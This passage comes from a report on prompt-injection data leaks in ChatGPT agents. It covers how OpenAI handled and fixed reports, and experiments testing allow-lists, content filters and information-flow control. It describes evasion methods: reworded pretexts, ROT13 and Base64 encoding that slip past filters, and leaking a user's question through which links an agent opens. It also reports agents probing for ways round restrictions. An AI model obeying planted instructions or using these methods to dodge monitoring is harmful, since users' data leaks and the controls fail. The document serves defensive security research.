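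The categories also overlap. AgentForger was a web flaw that delivered instructions to a model. The prompts in links that Tenable reported also delivered instructions to a model, and OpenAI's fix for them used a standard browser label. If those count as a web flaw, OpenAI did not always fix web flaws in days. The DNS channel, the package service and the Lockdown Mode bypass can't be used to test the pattern because Check Point's report dates are missing.

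The first fix for a conventional security flaw can also fail. SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that a researcher named Fathi bypassed OpenAI's fix for an account takeover flaw and found that the flaw affected all of ChatGPT's APIs. Fathi then worked with OpenAI to fix it fully.

How quickly OpenAI fixed a leak probably depended more on what it would have to give up than on the type of flaw. Few people would miss the instructions in an agent-builder link or a preview's ability to open windows outside its sandbox, so OpenAI could remove them. But blocking outside images in 2023 would have disrupted plugins, and stopping ChatGPT from opening unfamiliar addresses would have made it a poor research tool. For these, OpenAI needed a rule that kept most of the feature, which takes longer to design and is easier to get wrong.

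Microsoft's handling of the original image leak supports this explanation. Microsoft told Rehberger 68 days after his report that it had fixed the flaw in Bing Chat, and Embrace The Red's later account dates the fix itself to May 2023, which would be even sooner. Microsoft's block did not involve judging individual addresses, while OpenAI's more permissive check took about eight months.

A fast fix may also cover very little. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days, but only blocked one kind of link. Its fix for ZombieAgent took 20 times as long but blocked a whole class of addresses.

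### How did OpenAI handle the reports?

When Rehberger reported the image leak, OpenAI had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws. He reported it by email and found little interest in fixing it. OpenAI had a programme by the end of 2024, but Tenable had trouble getting a report to the right people. Tenable said it could not use Bugcrowd, the programme's platform, but its timeline doesn't give a reason. On 30 December, OpenAI's support staff repeatedly directed Tenable back to Bugcrowd, at one point saying the bounty programme was the only way they could help. Later that day, another staff member confirmed that Tenable already had the right address.

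Tenable sent the full report that day, and OpenAI added another person to the conversation on 3 January 2025. Tenable then asked for an update six times by mid-March, and its timeline records no answer. Tenable also asked five times about its separate report on the Bing bypass between January and early March, without an answer.

Rehberger also asked about the Azure bypass several times in the month before he published it, and got no reply. OpenAI's policy is to share progress when it has something noteworthy to report. That allows silence during a long investigation, but the fact that ShadowLeak no longer worked was surely noteworthy enough to tell Radware. Zenity had a better experience when it reported AgentForger. OpenAI acknowledged the report within a day, and Zenity praised the security team's fast response.

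A publication date sometimes seems to have sped up a fix. On 10 July 2025 Tenable reminded OpenAI that it would publish its findings on prompts in links the following Monday, and on 11 July OpenAI announced that the fix was complete. OpenAI also closed the Azure route around the month when Rehberger and Zenity made it public. OpenAI was already working on changes in both cases, so publicity may have affected the timing of the fixes without being the reason for them.

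OpenAI did not treat every report as a security flaw to fix. It closed Rehberger's May 2024 report about planted memories as a model safety issue, and marked Schwartzman's report on leaking data one character at a time as not applicable. OpenAI first told Permiso that it could not reproduce the ChatGPhish attack from the details supplied. On 1 May 2026 Permiso sent a fuller report with screenshots, which OpenAI classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published three weeks later.

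### What does the bounty programme cover?

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, which gave researchers a clearer way to report injection leaks. The programme accepts reports of cases where an attacker's text reliably hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. It covers OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT's agent and similar products. A report can qualify even if it does not meet the usual definition of a security vulnerability, a requirement that had been an obstacle for Rehberger's report on memories.

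The attack must work at least half the time. This threshold keeps OpenAI from investigating results that may never happen again, a real problem with software whose answers vary. But an attacker doesn't need that much reliability. If an attack worked one time in five and reached 1,000 people who used ChatGPT with their email, about 200 of them could have data stolen, yet the attack would fall below the threshold.

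The published rewards are too few to show how OpenAI values different leaks. It paid Parameter Labs $5,000 for the account takeover, which Goyal says it rated P1, its label for the most serious reports. *URGENT*, a write-up hosted by Bugcrowd, describes another P1 report that earned $2,000. In that case, Adam Uzonyi was using ChatGPT normally when it produced detailed information that had not come from his account or uploads. Radware's timelines for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent list no payment.

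### Has anyone stolen data from real users?

None of the researchers who reported these leaks describes a theft from a real user. Radware told The Record that it had not seen criminals use ShadowLeak. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence of malicious use of the DNS channel, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports the same for AgentForger. Duggan knew of no attacks using the Lockdown Mode bypass.

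One source disagrees. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, a machine-written entry in the public AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix. The entry names no victim, and Radware's account of the attack contains only demonstrations. The entry probably misreports those demonstrations as real thefts.

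The monitor's other entries make that explanation more likely. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) treats AgentFlayer as actual harm on the grounds that Zenity had demonstrated it and someone could have misused it. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) says only that ShadowLeak could have led to harm. The evidence for all three attacks was of the same kind. The monitor carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views, so its ZombieAgent entry is not an OECD finding.

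The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because victims who didn't notice a leak couldn't report it. Pascal Geenens of Radware said in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) that a company whose account had been compromised through ShadowLeak "wouldn't even know information was leaving".

OpenAI is better placed to look for traces of the attacks, if it kept records of the addresses its servers opened. ShadowLeak would appear in those records as visits to addresses ending in long encoded strings, and ZombieAgent as bursts of visits to dozens of nearly identical addresses. OpenAI has not mentioned searching for either pattern in its public statements about the two attacks.

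## What do experiments say about blocking the way out?

In laboratory tests from 2026, rules about where an agent could send data stopped leaks that warnings, special training and content filters let through. Most of these tests used small or old models, and their agents needed only a few destinations, so blocking other destinations was much easier than in ChatGPT. Other studies from the same year measured how much useful work such restrictions prevent, and how much an agent can reveal just by choosing which pages to open.

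### How rewording an attack changed the result

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a simple agent a dummy secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted server, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent could reply or use a tool for sending data, but the tool only recorded what the agent tried to send. Each trial used a clean page and a poisoned one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the poisoned page, so the planted text must have caused the leak.

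GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack in all 200 trials. Rahman and Kim then reworded one of the ten so it no longer looked like a request to disclose anything. Some versions presented the secret as a routine part of the task, such as a checksum (a short code for detecting errors) or a configuration setting. Others gave the attacker's server a name that resembled the trusted server's. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40 per cent of these trials, including every trial of the two most effective versions. Rewording also made a large difference to four of the five other models. The exception, Mistral 7B, already leaked in about a quarter of the plainly worded trials.

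Small changes in wording had large effects. Success rates for five paraphrases of the checksum attack ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and an attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96 per cent chance that at least one worked. Inventing a new pretext that worked was much harder, and 13 pages written with new pretexts failed in all 130 trials. An attacker would therefore do better to adapt a text that already works than to invent a new pretext.

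The instruction to keep the secret confidential had very little effect. When Rahman and Kim removed it, the success rate of the reworded attacks rose only from 32 to 38 per cent. They conclude that GPT-4o was treating the planted step as part of its task, rather than overcoming a reluctance to leak the secret.

OpenAI had released GPT-5 a year before the paper appeared, so these rates for GPT-4o don't measure how often ChatGPT leaks data now.

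### Which defences stopped the reworded attacks?

Rahman and Kim compared several defences on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Defence | How it works | Leaks with reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | The page and the instructions arrive together | 21.2% |
| Separate channel | The page arrives in a part of the prompt reserved for outside text | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | As above, with training to ignore instructions in that part | 32.5% |
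| Planner and reader | The model that chooses actions never sees the page | 0% |
| Allow-list | Software blocks sending to any server except the trusted one | 0% |

SecAlign is a published defence that its developers had tested mainly on text tasks. It stopped all 20 attempts at a standard injection, while the unprotected model followed the injected instructions every time. But that protection did not carry over to an agent guarding a secret. Each rate in the table comes from a single run, and repeating one of the GPT-4o tests changed its result by 8 percentage points, so the table doesn't show that SecAlign made matters worse.

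The allow-list's perfect score follows from how Rahman and Kim defined a leak. They counted sending the secret to any server except the trusted one, which is exactly what the allow-list blocks. Their experiment confirms that the model would try to leak the secret, but could not have revealed a weakness in the list.

In the planner-and-reader design, one model decides what to do without seeing the page, and another summarises the page without having access to the secret. The agent still produced good summaries for nine of ten clean pages, which the paper reports as 90 per cent utility. Summarising suits this design because the planner can decide what to do before the other model reads the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that in some tasks the planner can't choose the next step without seeing the untrusted content. Deep Research tasks are often like this because they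 involve following leads from one page to the next.

The agent also took only one step per trial, so the test could not have revealed a failure like the one Tenable found, in which ChatGPT acted on its browsing model's report in a later step.

Two defences that relied on a model's judgement also did well. When the instructions to GPT-4o listed the ways it must not pass on the secret and added "in any form", it stopped leaking the secret. Without those three words, the longer list failed in 49 per cent of trials. A separate model that only checked pages for planted instructions caught all 80 poisoned pages and raised no false alarms. But its prompt described the behaviour to look for, so Rahman and Kim treat that result as an upper limit.

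### Reading the destination or reading the content

A content filter has to recognise private data in whatever form it leaves. Rahman and Kim tried a filter that looked for the exact secret in data going to an untrusted server. They then told GPT-4o to disguise the secret, for instance by reversing it. Across six versions of the attack, the filter only reduced leaks from 57 to 50 per cent.

An improved filter undid the expected disguises before checking, and stopped every attack that used them. But it had no rule for ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and every attack using ROT13 got through. ShadowLeak's use of Base64 may have worked the same way.

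Another problem with using a language model as the filter is that the attacker's text can influence its judgement. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes tests on real Gmail and Notion accounts in which a model judged whether each transfer of information was appropriate. The model approved a leak of sensitive information because it took the leak to be part of coordinating medical treatment, an explanation that came from the attacker's page.

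A destination rule checks only where data is going, so no encoding of the data can get past it. OpenAI's public-URL rule has the same advantage, although it checks a whole address rather than a server. But a destination rule allows any data to go to an approved place, which AgentFlayer exploited by sending API keys to Azure.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured this weakness with a small local model working on coding tasks. Some tasks required it to upload a report to an approved service, and some attacks told it to include a secret in the upload. In their largest test, each setup faced 36 attack runs and 24 ordinary ones:

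| Setup | Attack runs that did harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 12 | 24 |
| Check on destinations and protected files | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with approved uploads allowed | 4 | 24 |
| As above, with a filter for secret text | 2 | 24 |

Harm included leaks and changes to protected files. Cutting off the network prevented all observed harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. Allowing approved uploads restored those tasks but also let secrets through. The filter looked for complete lines from the file containing the secret, so it missed an attack that sent the secret value without the label in front of it.

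Singh and Srinivasa then allowed the agent to send only a fixed public message, with or without a coded copy of a public file. Their strict version blocked both attacks but also rejected two legitimate uploads because of how the model had written a line break. A version that tolerated such differences blocked both attacks and allowed both uploads. The result is promising for routine reports, though it rests on two runs of each kind, and the approach would not work for ordinary email.

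### Warnings in the prompt and controls on the network

*Silent Egress* compared prompt-level and network-level defences on an agent running Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model. The software automatically previewed a web page containing an instruction for the model to send out an API key. In 95 per cent of successful attacks, the reply to the user looked harmless.

The researchers tried each defence 30 times against one version of the attack. With no defence, data leaked every time. A warning in the standing instructions reduced the leaks to 20 runs, while tags marking the page as untrusted made no difference. With both, data still leaked in 17 runs. An allow-list of four domains blocked every attempt.

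Some of the other perfect scores are less convincing. A control the paper calls "redirect detection" also stopped every leak, but it worked partly by looking for suspicious words in an address, including "collect". The paper's example attacks use an address containing that word, so the attacker might have avoided the block by choosing a different one. In the tests of two content filters, the model made far fewer attempts to send data, or none. The paper suggests that the model adapted to the monitoring, but doesn't explain how the model would have detected it.

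The test of the allow-list was also easy, because the researchers used an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. They did not test a compromised site or a redirect on a trusted one.

In the paper, Leak@1 fell by 73 per cent when the attacker split the key into four parts. This reflects harder detection more than greater safety, because Leak@1 covers only the first request, and a low score means that a filter checking that request would have less to find. The proportion of runs in which any data request reached the attacker fell much less, from 99 to 77 per cent, though that does not mean all four parts arrived. The measure also looks unreliable, because the corresponding score for the first three requests was lower than the score for the first one. That should be impossible, since the first three include the first.

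### Did ChatGPT leak the secret too?

Rahman and Kim also tried their reworded attacks on ChatGPT itself. They gave it a dummy secret in conversation and asked it to summarise web pages they had prepared. It did not leak the secret in any of 48 valid trials. With that many trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

They do not credit any particular safeguard, because they could see only ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT may have used a different model from the one they tested directly, or stricter standing instructions. Its browsing tool may have removed the planted text, or a separate filter may have detected it. Leaks in a reply may also be easier to prevent than leaks through other routes.

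*ChannelGuard* (2026) supports this caution. In its tests, models had similar safety scores for different reasons. GPT-5's score depended heavily on a filter supplied by Azure, while Claude's and Llama's scores came mainly from the models themselves. Anyone who moved GPT-5 to a service without that filter could lose much of the protection.

The 48 trials provide little evidence about OpenAI's address check, because Rahman and Kim counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, and they did not connect Gmail or any other service. The address check had nothing to block if the model never tried to send the secret.

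### What the restrictions cost

In these experiments the agent needed to contact only a few servers, so a short allow-list barely interfered with its work. Rahman and Kim say they can't tell from their test how often real work requires so few. ChatGPT's web search clearly needs to contact many more.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how access restrictions affected twelve recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 89 programming and other command-line tasks. The strictest setup allowed connections to only about 205 domains and also limited which files and system functions the agent could use. Success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points. The cost of running the models rose by 16 to 167 per cent, largely because agents spent time looking for ways round the restrictions.

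Davidovich and colleagues did not measure the effect of the network list separately. In about a quarter of the trials with complete records, the agent tried to reach a blocked site, but the list by itself made only one of the 89 tasks impossible. A programmer who can't download a package from one site can often get it from another, but someone asking ChatGPT about a particular company's announcement may have no substitute for that company's website.

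To avoid relying on a fixed list, some systems track where information came from, an approach called information-flow control. The software labels outside text as untrusted and stops it from influencing sensitive actions. *SPA* (2026) tested this on an agent that already planned its actions before reading outside text. Tracking reduced the number of successful attacks from four out of 949 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 53 to 29 per cent, a large loss for stopping four attacks. *APPA* (2026) tries to reduce such losses by helping the agent find an acceptable alternative when an action is blocked. It reports that no attacks succeeded with the controls on, compared with 30 to 39.5 per cent with them off.

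Defences in the prompt can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026) tested one on GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4o. The attacks used skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load for a task. The defence marked files produced by a skill as untrusted and asked the agent to check them before acting on them. It reduced the attack success rate from 84 to 59 per cent, but the pass rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 87 to 56 per cent.

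### Leaks through the choice of page

The allow-list tests did not try to leak data by choosing among permitted addresses, which is the main weakness left in OpenAI's public-URL rule. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, studied a related leak in four agents running GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Liang and colleagues' method infers a user's question from the links the agent opens, without asking the agent to send private data. A link on an ordinary page leads to the attacker's site, which lists references on several topics. The agent opens the one most relevant to the user's question, and the site then lists narrower topics. If the agent chooses immune responses from a list of medical subjects, for example, the attacker learns something about what the user asked. After about six choices, they could reconstruct most of the main ideas in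 a question.

The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the attacker's guesses that are right with the share of the real ideas the attacker finds. A perfect score is 1. The attack scored 0.89 on questions from the website StackExchange, counting only cases where the agent followed the links far enough to reveal something. When the researchers replaced the agent's choices with random ones, the score fell to 0.10, so the information came from the choices. By contrast, an ordinary injection that told the agents to send out a secret succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

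Four existing defences, including a filter on tool requests and a form of information-flow control, lowered the score by no more than 0.03. The agent was opening relevant pages, as its user wanted, and its requests contained no private text for the defences to detect.

The attack reveals topics and personal traits rather than exact passwords or keys. Liang and colleagues did not test it on ChatGPT or against the public-URL rule. That rule would normally block the new pages their site created in response to the agent's choices. An attacker could instead prepare a fixed set of pages, but they would probably fit each user's question less well. Rehberger's proposed ban on repeat visits would not stop the attack, because the agent opens a different page each time.

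Liang and colleagues propose having software download every page linked from a site. The model then reads the saved copies, so the attacker can't tell which page it chose. When the agent requests anything else, the software mixes that request with unrelated ones. This lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.39, mainly by filling the attacker's results with wrong guesses. It also raised the average number of pages downloaded per question from 6.5 to about 28. Lockdown Mode, which relies on pages OpenAI has already stored, avoids most of that extra traffic.
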